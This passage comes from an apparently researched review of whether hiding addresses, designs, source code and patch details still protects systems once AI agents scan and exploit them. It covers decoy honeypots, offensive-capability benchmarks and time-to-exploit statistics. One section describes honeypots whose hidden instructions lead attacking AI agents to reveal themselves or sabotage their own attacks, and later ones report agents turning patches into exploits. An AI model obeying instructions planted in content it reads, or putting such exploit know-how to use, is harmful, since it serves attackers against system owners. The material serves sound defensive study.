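Pletinckx, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiably Vulnerable*, ran a similar test in 2021 with a control. They set up pairs of sites with unguessable names. One site in each pair had an ordinary certificate, and the other had one the researchers had signed themselves, which never appeared in a log. Someone looked up the logged name after 23 seconds, and the first web request followed after 84 seconds. Traffic surged again each time the certificate was renewed, every 60 days. Over about six months, the logged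 site on IPv4 received web requests from 90 addresses and its control from 34.

The 84 seconds is a single measurement, because each condition had only one site. But Kondracki, So and Nikiforakis saw the same behavior on a larger scale in *Uninvited Guests*, a study of bots that watch the logs and probe new sites as they appear. The paper's *Artifact Appendix* (2022) reports more than 1.5 million requests from 31,898 addresses.

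Even a site that exists for only a few minutes can attract an attacker this way. The engineer Connor Tumbleson describes a developer who thought they were working locally when they briefly opened a site on their own computer to the internet for a test. The service they used automatically obtained a certificate. An attacker noticed the log entry, identified the site's software with one or two requests, and stole a secret within a few more.

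The logs also help attackers find neglected servers, because a missed certificate renewal makes a server easier to pick out. Pletinckx and colleagues used one log to list sites whose last known certificate had expired, then contacted 1.19 billion of them. About 11 million were still online with an expired certificate. These tended to run more outdated software, with more known flaws. New sites, by contrast, were no more likely to have a known flaw than sites that had just renewed.

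### What unusual ports and IPv6 still hide

In *LZR*, Izhikevich, Teixeira and Durumeric (2021) scanned samples of the IPv4 internet in 2019 and found that only 3% of HTTP services run on port 80. They calculated that finding 90% of services that use TLS would require scanning 40,000 ports, which would take more than three and a half years on a single fast line.

Few services on unexpected ports seem to be valuable systems that somebody carefully hid. Izhikevich and colleagues found that these services were less secure on average, and they traced this to internet-connected devices that run insecure services on nonstandard ports. An unexpected port also does little to conceal what a service is once someone tries connecting to it. The researchers' program, LZR, recognizes 99% of identifiable services on unexpected ports within five connection attempts.

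Commercial scanners try unusual ports. In a 2025 experiment, Driftnet, a British security company, probed 43,918 of the 65,536 possible ports. Using an unusual port still gives some protection against an attacker who checks only the common ones, but less against one who can use the results of a company's existing broad scan.

The Driftnet figure comes from *How Did You Find That Address?* (Kappes, Steger and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of how scanners find machines on IPv6. The researchers set aside a huge block of unused IPv6 addresses and registered 62 website names that led to it. Each time someone looked up one of the names, their server replied with addresses it had never given out before, so when a probe arrived, the researchers could tell which lookup had revealed its target.

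Before the researchers published the names, the block received almost no traffic. From April to October 2025 it received 9.4 million packets from 613 networks, and 89% of the packets went to addresses that the server had given out. Driftnet alone sent about three quarters of the packets, so the total is a poor measure of how many people scan IPv6. More than half of the networks that found a name always probed the address within a minute of the lookup. Pletinckx and colleagues saw the same contrast in 2021, when their logged IPv6 site received about 2,700 packets and its control received none.

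Keeping a list of domain names closed still reduces scanning. The registry for .com supplies its full list to approved applicants, and the Swiss registry publishes its list openly, but the Dutch registry gives access only selectively. Kappes and colleagues registered four names under each ending. Scanners came from 232 networks for the .com names, 171 for the Swiss names and only 31 for the Dutch names.

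Real IPv6 servers are probably easier to find than the ones in this test, because the maintainers of a widely used public list of active IPv6 addresses had agreed to leave out the researchers' address block. They would normally add a server's address once they found its name. Only a machine with a random IPv6 address that appears in no public record still has strong protection.

### Decoys and what they record

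A network telescope shows that somebody sent a probe, but rarely what they would have done if a real service had answered. To learn that, researchers use honeypots, decoy systems that attract and record attacks. *Good Bot, Bad Bot* describes an early large example that used 100 fake websites over seven months. The sites received 26.4 million requests from more than 287,000 addresses, and 76,396 of those addresses belonged to clearly malicious bots.

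The same thing now happens to AI servers. Ollama is a popular program for running language models on one's own machine, and by default it doesn't ask for a password. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) reports that Shodan lists nearly 20,000 Ollama servers that anyone can reach. Some owners may not know that their servers are exposed. Elzer and colleagues built imitation servers with no real model behind them and ran four for 84 days from June 29, 2026, two in a commercial cloud and two on a university network.

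The decoys recorded 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses, or about 870 requests per decoy per day. About 79% were only queries about the server's models or software version. Most of the prompts were trivial, such as simple sums or requests to repeat a word, and the senders were probably checking that the model worked. Attacks were much rarer. Some visitors tried to read files containing passwords or keys, and others tried to run programs that mine cryptocurrency. A few tried to create altered models that would ask the server's users for bitcoin.

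Fewer than half of the addresses requested the server's front page, which a visitor with no prior information might try first. Elzer and colleagues suggest that some visitors had already found the servers through an index such as Shodan, or had divided the work among several addresses. The servers were noticed even though they ran a fairly new kind of software.

The study measured attacks on AI systems, but people or simple scripts may have carried out those attacks. Recognizing attacks by AI agents requires a different kind of decoy. In late 2024, two research teams independently built honeypots containing hidden instructions that a language model might follow but an ordinary script would ignore. One set of instructions got an agent to reveal itself, and the other got it to sabotage its own attack. Companies have since trained models to resist such instructions, so the method has become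 less reliable.

Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, identified models by differences in how they write, a method that doesn't depend on tricking the model into following orders. Their decoys ask for something a real service might require, such as a written reason for a change, before handing over fake credentials. Using the wording of the replies and any name the agent gave for itself, the researchers picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. They could also tell which of four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools) was in use 92% of the time. Agents told to give a false name still left useful clues in their writing.

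The researchers ran these tests in a laboratory, using agents they had launched themselves and models whose writing they had already sampled, so the results don't show how common such agents are on the internet. None of these studies estimates what share of attack traffic comes from agents.

Agents take part in real attacks. Pasquini and colleagues mention one campaign in which Palo Alto Networks identified the attacker's model and harness, but only because the attacker had accidentally left log files exposed. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of ARTEX, a free program that coordinates several agents in an attack. ARTEX came out in July 2026, and by late August both criminals and spies were using it. Some of them gained high-level access within hours of first targeting a victim.

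Low counts of AI agents in honeypots, the decoy systems researchers set up to record attacks, would not show that agents are rare in serious attacks. *SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on honeypots and language models, divides attackers into scripted bots, AI agents and skilled people. Deployed decoys mostly record the bots. An attacker who has already chosen a particular hospital or bank has no reason to visit a researcher's decoy, and one with a valuable new method may check for decoys before using it. A decoy also cannot record an agent that is looking for flaws in a copy of a program on the attacker's own computer.

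### Whether decoys still fool AI agents

Decoy systems, or honeypots, also rely on obscurity, since they protect real systems only while attackers can't tell the two apart. Even simple programs can identify many of them. Bridges and colleagues cite a study that used only 20 patterns, based on the default responses of common open-source honeypots, to find more than 19,000 honeypots online.

Roh and colleagues tested whether decoys designed for a specific application could protect it from AI agents. Before each attack, a language model read the application's code and planned fake pages and credentials for it. Once a visitor interacted with a decoy or attacked in a way the plan had predicted, a router sent all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. The table shows how often the attacker compromised the real application.

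| Attacker | Applications tested | Compromised without decoys | Compromised with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40, also used to design the defense | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX | The same 40 | 20 | 0 (31 valid runs) |
| ARTEX | 20 new ones | 15 | 0 |

ARTEX found a working attack in about half of its runs against the decoys, but the attack succeeded only on the copy. Although the agents' instructions told them to be skeptical of convenient shortcuts, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 120 runs, counting those with a more elaborate version of the defense. In five of those 30 runs, it correctly labeled something else as a decoy in the same report. Planning the decoys cost about $2 per application and took between 7 and 16 minutes, so cheap AI helps defenders here too.

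Much of the protection came from moving the attacker to a copy. AgentTrap, another system that Roh and colleagues discuss, placed fake pages beside the real weak point, which the agent could still reach. This only reduced successful attacks from 95.8% to 79.2%. The router's task was also easier in the tests than it would be in practice, because it could always identify the attacker's requests. On the internet, an attacker could avoid being recognized by switching to a new address.

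Agents can also recognize decoys much better when told what to look for. Pasquini and colleagues cite an agent that identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its prompt listed specific clues, but only 19% without them. Those honeypots were widely available, while Roh and colleagues tailored their decoys to each application, so the two results are compatible. Decoys can fool current agents, but one that many defenders use unchanged will probably stop working once attackers share a description of it.

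### How much was gone before AI agents

The earliest work that Roh and colleagues cite on agents breaking into websites dates from 2024. By then, keeping its location obscure gave almost no protection to a server on an ordinary IPv4 address and a common port. Few people used ZMap in 2014 and the Merit archive has many gaps, so it is hard to date the loss of this protection exactly, but it was gone by 2021. That year, scanners requested a newly logged website within a minute and a half, and mass scanning for Log4Shell began within a day of its disclosure.

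Agents probably won't make the remaining hidden addresses much easier to find, because a clever attacker can't try random IPv6 addresses any faster than a simple program can. Agents could still make a difference by searching public records for careless mentions of an address.

Language models will probably have a larger effect after someone has found a machine. Tumbleson tried GLM 5.3, a publicly available model, on some internal projects for a few dollars. Older automated tools had tried every technique built into them, but the model first identified the likely software, then looked only for weaknesses that might apply, and found one. This is one engineer's experience, but if it is typical, owners of unusual or homemade software can no longer expect automated attackers to find the server and move on.

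## Experiments that withhold information from AI agents

Researchers can measure how much hiding a design protects a target by varying how much they tell AI agents about the design and comparing how often the agents succeed. If hiding the design works, agents that know less about it should succeed less often.

### Secret defenses in memory chips

Rowhammer is a weakness in DRAM, the main memory of most computers, in which repeatedly accessing one row of memory can flip bits in the rows next to it. According to Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem*, attackers can use the flipped bits to access data, gain extra privileges or disable a service.

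Hardware makers build in defenses against Rowhammer and rely on the secrecy of the designs as an extra layer of protection. In the Microsoft Research paper *AI Agents Can Defeat Security by Obscurity for Rowhammer Defenses*, Saroiu, Wolman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this secrecy still helps. They set AI agents against seven defenses under three conditions: white-box, where the attacker knows the design; gray-box, where the attacker knows part of it; and black-box, where the attacker can only watch how the system behaves.

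The agents had to find sequences of memory accesses that would flip bits despite the defense, trigger as many protective refreshes as possible, or stall the memory controller (which manages traffic to and from the chips) for as long as possible. Flipping bits was the most serious of these. Extra refreshes and stalls don't corrupt data, but they slow the machine down for everyone using it.

The agents achieved these goals no matter how much information the researchers withheld. Saroiu and colleagues conclude that designers should not count secrecy as a layer of defense. Secrecy could still mean that an agent needs more time or attempts, but a computer may keep the same memory chips for years, so a short delay adds little protection.

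All seven defenses were underprovisioned, meaning that they lacked the resources to stop every possible attack pattern, so each had a weakness for the agents to find. A defense that could stop every pattern would have no such weakness, whether or not the agents knew its design. The study therefore shows that secrecy doesn't protect a weak defense, but it doesn't show that agents can break a strong one.

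Full protection slows the computer down, which gives designers a reason to provide less of it. *Loaded Dice* (2026) compares two protection designs for memory so fragile that 250 accesses to a row can flip a bit. The older design, MINT, slows a computer by 10.7% on average, while the new one, PrISM, slows it by 1.5%, so the trade-off may become less severe.

The defenses in commercial chips probably lie between the seven test cases and a perfect defense. *Phoenix* (Meyer, Jattke and colleagues, 2026) reverse engineered the advanced defenses in DDR5, a recent generation of memory, for the first time. These have far fewer blind spots than the defenses in DDR4, and an effective attack has to precisely track thousands of refreshes. Kaveh Razavi, a co-author, described such work as "painstaking reverse engineering" in a talk at TU Graz, an Austrian university. According to the abstract of TU Graz's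 *Rowhammer bit flips a decade later* (2026), DRAM is as insecure as it was ten years ago, while checking it independently is becoming too expensive for academics. If agents can also reverse engineer the defenses in commercial chips cheaply, keeping those defenses secret will lose most of its remaining value.

Secrecy also hinders defenders. *The Price of Secrecy* (Saroiu, Wolman and Cojocar, 2022) describes how memory makers hide the internal layout of their chips from designers of memory controllers. Without the layout, any Rowhammer defenses those designers add are less efficient and leave more gaps.

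### Flaws with and without a description

Two years before the Rowhammer study, withholding information greatly reduced an agent's success. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 15 published flaws in open-source software. Given the CVE description of each flaw, the agent exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) in at least one of five attempts. Without the descriptions, it exploited one (7%). Nine other models and two widely used scanners exploited none, even with the descriptions.

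Without descriptions, GPT-4 identified the correct flaw in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of them, so the 7% success rate understates how often it found the flaw. The 87% success rate allowed for repeated attempts, and single attempts succeeded only 40% of the time. The agent could also search the web, so other people's published instructions may have helped it. Fang and colleagues put the cost at $8.80 per successful exploit, compared with a rough estimate of $25 for a human expert.

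Later tests varied the information more finely. *CyberGym* (2025) has more than a thousand tasks in which an agent must crash a vulnerable program. Its four levels differ only in what the agent receives. At the standard level, the agent gets the source code and a description of the flaw. Higher levels add a record of the crash and then the fix, and both additions greatly improved the results of GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) calls the standard level the most realistic because it resembles the position of a developer with a new bug report. An attacker who reads a public fix is closer to the highest level.

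In early 2026, at least some agents still did worse when they had less information about a flaw. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists scores for a system named AXE on a version of CVE-Bench, another test that uses real flaws. AXE exploited 25% of the flaws when it had partial information and 7.5% when it had none, according to the site's *Automated Vulnerability Exploitation on CVE-Bench zero-day vulnerabilities (test)*. The same site lists a score of 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in *Cybersecurity vulnerability remediation on CVE-Bench 1.0*. But the listing doesn't specify what information the model had about each flaw, so we can't tell from these scores how much the gap has narrowed.

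The hardest test of this kind gives no hint that a flaw exists. In *Introducing CatastropheBench* (2026), the security company ZeroPath describes asking leading models to find an unknown flaw in some of the internet's most important software and write an exploit that would let an outsider run code on it. Every model scored zero in July 2026. Stronger models have come out since, so the score is probably best treated as a baseline. Many skilled people had also already searched this software for flaws, and agents have done much better on less thoroughly examined programs, including closed-source ones.

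### From a patch to a working attack

An attacker can see from a public fix which code was wrong. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly an agent can work back from a fix to the flaw. The test set was 100 Linux kernel flaws that researchers had already exploited for a Google program that pays for demonstrated attacks. The agent received the fix and the vulnerable kernel but had no internet access. It succeeded if it wrote a program that crashed the kernel by triggering the flaw.

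The better of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, reproduced 56 of the 100 flaws in one run. A successful attempt took 12 minutes and cost $2.49 on average, and none took longer than 34 minutes. Including failed attempts, each success cost about $7.20. Repeating the runs raised the total to 64 flaws.

Older automated tools are much slower. Pu and colleagues also ran their agent on 85 of the 100 flaws that the developers of SyzDirect had used. SyzDirect, the best earlier method, sends many trial inputs to the repaired part of the kernel. The agent reproduced 67% of its 85 flaws in an average of 17 minutes, while SyzDirect's developers had reported 42% of their 100 and an average of almost 12 hours.

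Memorization doesn't explain much of the agent's success. It reproduced 59% of the flaws from Google's KernelCTF program that were fixed before the model's training data ended and 52% of those fixed later, a difference that could easily be chance. It had more trouble with race conditions, which are flaws that appear only when two operations happen with a particular timing, and reproduced 29% of them compared with about 64% of the rest.

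The study also tested the Linux custom of fixing flaws without drawing attention to them. Each fix comes with a message from the developer, and Pu and colleagues sorted these messages by how much they revealed. They then repeated the experiment without the messages.

| What the developer's message revealed | Flaws | Reproduced with the message | Reproduced without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of a flaw that could be triggered | 13 | 6 | 6 |
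| A flaw, but not how to trigger it | 79 | 44 | 29 |
| A flaw and how to trigger it | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| All | 100 | 56 | 39 |

Removing the messages reduced the number of successes by about 30%, so a vague message still gives some protection. But the agent reproduced almost half of the flaws whose messages revealed nothing about the flaw, and it reproduced 39 of the 100 flaws from the code changes alone. The agent had an advantage over an attacker who reads ordinary Linux changes, because it knew that every fix it received repaired a security flaw.

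An attacker could make up for that by spending money. Running an agent on all 168 CVEs that kernel developers scored on April 25, 2026, would cost about $700 at the study's average. Even if every attempt failed, the total would be about $1,000, based on the average cost of a failure.

Louis Nyffenegger, founder of the training company PentesterLab, draws the same conclusion from practice. Developers have long hidden security fixes among unrelated changes, which worked because people gave up on reading thousands of lines. Nyffenegger thinks models don't tire in this way, so adding noise no longer helps much, but misleading readers about why the code changed still might (PentesterLab, 2026).

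One failure in the Linux study suggests Nyffenegger may be right about this. Neither the message nor the changed code named the object in memory that an attack would corrupt, and both pointed to a related one. The agent targeted that one instead and failed in every version of the experiment. The developers hadn't meant to mislead anyone, and a stronger model might not make the same mistake. Deliberately misleading fixes would also mislead honest reviewers, and companies trying to decide which updates are urgent.

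Crashing a program is only the first part of most attacks. An attacker usually wants to take control, and modern systems have several protections that make this difficult even with a known flaw. *ExploitGym* (2026) tests this second part separately, with 898 tasks based on real flaws. In each task, the agent starts with an input that triggers the flaw and has to run code it has no permission to run.

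Newer models are better at this stage too. Anthropic tested how reliably its models could develop proofs of concept, programs that demonstrate an attack, for 18 published flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in all 50 trials for seven of the flaws, while Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for only one. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers call Mythos Preview's ability a step-change over earlier models. They were most worried that it could both turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine those blocks into a complete attack. This was a main reason its release was restricted.

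An agent's reliability affects what an attacker can plan on. An agent that succeeds one time in ten may still be cheap to run, but when it fails, the attacker can't tell whether the cause was bad luck or a flaw that isn't exploitable. If an agent nearly always succeeds, the time from a fix to an attack depends mainly on how soon someone notices the fix.

### Software without its source code

Most commercial software reaches users only as machine code, which lacks the names and structure that make source code readable. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (Lee, Kim and Zhang, 2026) tested how much this hinders agents, using 20 Windows components that run with high privileges but accept requests from ordinary programs. The components contained 64 functions with flaws that an attacker could reach.

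The researchers' own agent, SLYP, found all 64. OpenAI's Codex found 61 and Anthropic's Claude Code found 49, though both are general programming assistants and had no special tools for the job. The best conventional analysis program found at most 35 and raised many false alarms. By the spring of 2026, then, closed code was a weak obstacle to finding flaws of this kind.

Proving that the flaws were real was harder. SLYP produced a working crash in 67.5% of cases, but neither programming assistant produced any until the researchers gave them SLYP's tools, which made them competitive. The assistants' main limitation had been a lack of tools, which anyone can build once and share.

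SLYP also found 39 previously unreported flaws in Windows services and kernel drivers. By the time the paper appeared, Microsoft had paid $203,000 in rewards for them, and 23 had received CVEs. These findings are stronger evidence than the benchmark scores because no published description of the flaws existed. But the researchers did tell SLYP which functions outsiders could call and what type of flaw to look for.

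Updates also reveal information about closed software. In *Patch2Vuln*, David and Gervais (2026) gave a GPT-5.5 agent pairs of compiled Ubuntu packages from before and after an update. The source code for these packages is public, but the agent could not see it, read the security notices, or search the web. Of the 25 pairs, 20 contained security fixes and five were controls without any.

The agent located the security change in 10 of the 20 cases and correctly named the type of flaw in 11. It did not falsely report a flaw in any of the controls. In seven of the 10 cases it missed, the conventional software that prepared the comparison had left out the relevant function or its context, so the model lacked the evidence it needed. It located the change in 10 of the 13 cases where it had that evidence. Better preparation software would therefore help even if the models stayed the same.

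David and Gervais's agent never crashed a program, but it could only choose from a short list of safe, limited tests, and exploitation was not its goal. Its results are therefore weak evidence that machine code still protects a flaw after an update. *CyberBinGym* (November 2026) sets agents the harder task of turning compiled updates into working exploits. The updates in its 100 tasks are also noisier than a typical small repair. The median update changed about 1,000 lines across some 30 files, and the largest changed more than a million lines.

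None of these studies ran the same agent on the same flaws with and without source code, so their results don't show exactly how much protection closed code still gives. Comparing the 39% from one study with the 50% from the other would be meaningless, because the Linux agent had to cause a crash, while David and Gervais counted a success when their agent pointed to the right function.

### Reconstructing a hidden design

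An agent that can check its own answers can still succeed after many wrong guesses. This helps explain the results on memory chips and kernels, where the agent can check whether a bit flipped or the system crashed. Checking answers also helps agents recover a design from the finished product.

By October 2026, hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games, work that used to take teams of volunteers years. According to 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026), the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced its closure that month because AI had broken the community side of the work. AI also produced mostly functional clones of Adobe and Microsoft Office products. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) points out that game reconstruction suits agents because software can compare each attempt with the original.

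Making a game's code readable may do little to weaken its maker's security. The same kind of work would matter more on a firewall, because a firewall's security depends partly on keeping its code hidden.

Another example, from October 2026, concerns the "seed" numbers that the US National Security Agency supplied for the elliptic curves in a cryptography standard adopted in 2000. The agency never explained where the numbers came from, and some people suspected that it had chosen them to create a backdoor. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the answer in less than half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator whose starting value was taken from the computer's clock, which makes a backdoor much less plausible. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had offered a bounty for the answer three years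 earlier, reproduced the result.

Earlier searchers had followed an NSA employee's recollection that the seeds came from a joke phrase. They could have checked the right answer as easily as Claude did, but they were searching for a phrase. The seeds looked like long random values, but they depended on the time, and a clock that counts seconds has only about 31.5 million values in a year. The episode exposed no secret key, and the curves had always been public. But it shows that a hidden method can seem as hard to guess as a key until someone thinks of the right kind of method to try.

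### What laboratory tests leave out

Researchers usually know that their tests have an answer. All 100 Linux flaws were exploitable, and all 20 Windows components contained flaws. A real attacker may spend days on a hospital's scheduling program without knowing whether it has a weakness worth finding. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) comes closer to this situation in its least informative tasks, which give the agent only a web address or the entry point to a simulated network, although researchers still built these targets for the agent to attack. In the most informative website tasks, the agent knows nearly as much as someone who has read a public notice about the flaw.

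The agents could also fail without alerting anyone. In the Linux experiment, the better model wrote an average of seven versions of its test program for each flaw, and it could restart the machine after each crash. On someone else's server, repeated crashes might alert the owner. That risk protects a company's internal tools more than popular software, which attackers can test on their own machines.

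These tests also had no defenders responding to the attacks. A company can block a suspicious visitor, change a password or take a vulnerable server offline as soon as it notices an attack. The decoys that Roh and colleagues built stopped most attacks, which suggests that responding to attackers can make a large difference.

Other features of the tests make agents look weaker than they would be if an attacker used them. Researchers limit the time or money for each attempt, and some restrict the agent to safe actions. By the time they publish, newer models are often available. An attacker with a valuable target can use the newest model and keep paying for attempts until one works.

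## What exploitation records say about the time from disclosure to attack

If agents help real attackers as much as they help researchers in a laboratory, attacks should come sooner after disclosure than they used to. Security companies and governments record when attackers first used each flaw, so a large change should appear in their records.

The most widely quoted figures come from Google, whose Mandiant unit investigates break-ins for clients. Google's threat intelligence group measured a mean time to exploit of 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, and estimated −7 days for 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The group counts from the patch's release, so −7 means the first known attack came, on average, a week before the patch.

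*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) concludes that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists. But Kutscher adds that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and blames the vast majority of successful break-ins on "fundamental human and systemic failures". Mandiant did see attackers use AI that year. Some malware queried language models while running to evade detection, and one password stealer looked for AI tools on the victim's machine and used them to search for configuration files. Neither example involved finding a flaw or writing an exploit.

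### How Mandiant built the series

Mandiant's analysts collect flaws that attackers have used, look for the earliest dated attack on each, and count the days between it and the patch. Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan (2020), in *Think Fast*, did this for 60 flaws from the start of 2018 to the third quarter of 2019. They warned that some attacks had probably started earlier, because victims and investigators often don't publish the date of a first attack and some attacks go unnoticed.

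Rigby's *Time-To-Exploit* reports a mean time to exploit of 63 days for 2018 and 2019 together and 44 days for 2020 and early 2021. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* continues the series with 32 days for 2021 and 2022 and 5 days for 2023. Mandiant also reports the share of zero-days for three of these periods.

| Period | Flaws studied | Attacked before the patch | Mean time to exploit |
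|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 60 | 58% | 63 days |
| 2021–22 | 246 | 62% | 32 days |
| 2023 | 138 | 70% | 5 days |

In all three periods of Mandiant's data, attackers exploited more than half of the flaws before a patch existed. The median time from patch to exploit was therefore already negative in 2018–19, when the mean was 63 days. The typical flaw did not go from being exploited after its patch to being exploited before it, so something else must explain much of the fall in the mean.

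One likely cause is that the 2023 sample excluded very long delays. The 2018–19 sample included flaws with CVE numbers from 2010 and 2012 that Mandiant first saw attackers use in 2019. A single eight-year delay adds 49 days to the mean delay of 60 flaws. The 2023 sample contained only flaws disclosed that year, and Mandiant published its analysis in 2024, so every delay in it had to be shorter than two years.

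Mandiant's five-day mean for 2023 also omits 15 flaws with unusually long times, and including them raises it to 47 days, according to prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks*. For the mean to rise that much, the 15 flaws must average about 390 days. Yet attackers took longer than six months to exploit only two of the flaws they first used after a patch, according to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*. Mandiant therefore probably counted long times as positive numbers whether the attack came before or after the patch. If so, the figures of 5 days for 2023 and −1 day for 2024 aren't directly comparable, and some of the drop comes from the change in method.

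Attackers who started after the patch don't seem to have become much faster during these years. Metrick and colleagues' percentages imply that attackers first used about 25 of the 60 flaws after the patch, and that they used about 28% of those 25 within a week and 64% within a month. For 2023, CPO Magazine reports that attackers used 29% of 41 such flaws within a week and 56% within a month. These samples are too small to rule out a change, but they show no sign of a large one. In 2018–19, Mandiant already saw likely attacks on nine flaws within two days of someone publishing attack code.

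### Why a mean misleads

A mean can be negative even if most attacks come well after disclosure. Suppose attackers use nine flaws 10 days after disclosure and a tenth flaw 160 days before it. These times sum to −70 days, so the mean is −7, the same as Google's estimate for 2025. The median is +10, and the owners of nine of the ten products have ten days to act.

Long zero-day campaigns like the one in this example happened before AI agents existed. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) cites a 2012 study by Bilge and Dumitraş, who searched data from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure. The attacks had gone on for between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, averaging 312 days. Two flaws like these in a sample of 100 would lower the mean by about six days, which is the whole change between Google's figures for 2024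 and 2025.

Better investigation can have the same effect. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Oracle's business software as early as August 9, 2025, with suspicious activity from July 10. Counting that activity as an attack lowers the flaw's time to exploit by 30 days, although the attackers did nothing differently. The paper also counts 100 zero-days exploited in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, so the more negative mean doesn't reflect a steady rise in their number.

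Late exploits can distort a mean in the opposite direction. Householder and colleagues (2020) studied 75,807 CVEs and found public attack code for 3,164 of them. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy point out that the median time until someone published the code was 2 days, but the mean was 91 days.

The date of the first attack is also a poor measure of how many people are at risk. In the data from 11 million computers, the volume of attacks on a flaw grew up to 100,000-fold after disclosure. If spies use a zero-day against a few embassies, its time to exploit is negative, but most other owners of the software face little danger until the flaw becomes public.

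### What other companies report

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on exploited flaws, publishes medians and shares instead of a mean. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers the 495 known exploited vulnerabilities that VulnCheck added to its catalog in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 23.4% of them by the day the CVE was published, down from 28.9% in 2025. If attackers were increasingly striking before disclosure, this share should have risen.

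The median time from a CVE's publication to KEV status did get shorter, from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The two results are compatible because a larger share of KEVs reached that status soon after publication. In 2025, about 21% of KEVs fell between the day after publication and day 120. In the first half of 2026, about 27% fell between the day after publication and day 80. One would expect agents to make a difference in this period, because attackers can work from a public description and often a public fix.

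But other changes could also have moved the median. Content management systems, the programs that run many websites, accounted for a third of the KEVs, a larger share than in the past. Many of those flaws were in plugins for WordPress, the most popular such system. Patchstack, a company that tracks these plugins, was the first to report exploitation of 70 of the 495 KEVs. If such a company starts reporting attacks sooner, the median falls even if attackers are no faster.

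The number of flaws that attackers exploit quickly has barely changed. About 200 CVEs from the first half of 2026 became KEVs (known exploited vulnerabilities) within 31 days, compared with 194 for 2025 and 196 for 2024. The 2026 count may still grow as more reports arrive. Over the same six months, the number of published CVEs grew by 45% from the previous half-year, while the number of new KEVs grew by only 10%.

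Garrity also matched VulnCheck's catalog against 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI, including some from Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws in that half-year. This suggests that AI-found flaws are not especially attractive to attackers, though many were so new that attackers had little time to use them. The comparison doesn't show how often attackers use AI, since the list covers flaws that researchers found and reported.

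Garrity concludes that the evidence doesn't support the alarm about AI-assisted discovery. VulnCheck has a commercial interest in that conclusion, because a list of the few flaws attackers use is most valuable to customers who believe they can fix the rest later.

Rapid7, which sells tools for reducing exposure to attacks, gives a more alarming account. Its *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) counts newly disclosed flaws with severity scores of 7 to 10 that attackers have used. The number rose from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025. Meanwhile, the median time from publication to a listing in CISA's catalog fell from 8.5 days to 5.0, and the mean fell from 61.0 days to 28.5. Rapid7 describes this as the collapse of the "predictive window" and advises security chiefs to reduce their exposure before attackers arrive.

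Some of the growth that Rapid7 reports must come from better records. Rapid7 counted only 7 exploited flaws for 2022, while Mandiant tracked 246 that were disclosed in 2021 and 2022. Rapid7 leaves out less severe flaws, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The date of a CISA listing also depends on how quickly the agency acts. CISA was the first to report exploitation of only 19 of VulnCheck's 495 known exploited vulnerabilities. VulnCheck's honeypots recorded attacks on 61 of the 495, and CISA had listed 12 of those 61 by the time of Garrity's report.

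The companies' figures for 2025 are so far apart mainly because they measure different things.

| Company | Count starts | Count ends | Statistic | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Patch | First known attack | Mean | −7 days (estimate) |
| Rapid7 | Publication | CISA listing | Median | 5.0 days |
| Rapid7 | Publication | CISA listing | Mean | 28.5 days |
| VulnCheck | CVE publication | KEV status, by earliest evidence | Median | 120 days |

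In another series, from the threat intelligence vendor Flashpoint, time to exploit fell from 745 days in 2020 to 44 days in 2025, according to ThreatCluster's *Time to Exploit Vulnerabilities Drops 94% in Five Years* (2026).

The steepest fall, from 2.3 years to −23 hours in 2026, appears in a series quoted by StackHawk, another security vendor. StackHawk is right that a few extreme zero-days can't explain the fall, because the series is a trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest values. But trimming doesn't remove the bias if most of the exploitation dates from the early years were recorded late for the same reason.

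In *Zero Day Clock*, the security researcher Jericho (2026) raises this problem with the public dashboard of that name, which also begins in 2018. Hardly anyone was keeping lists of exploited flaws then. VulnCheck was founded in 2021, and CISA's catalog opened on November 3 of that year. If a flaw published in 2018 is dated only by its CISA listing, its measured time to exploit is at least 1,038 days, even if attackers used it on the day of publication. A flaw published in 2025 can't have had such a long delay by 2026. A series built this way would fall steeply even if attackers hadn't changed.

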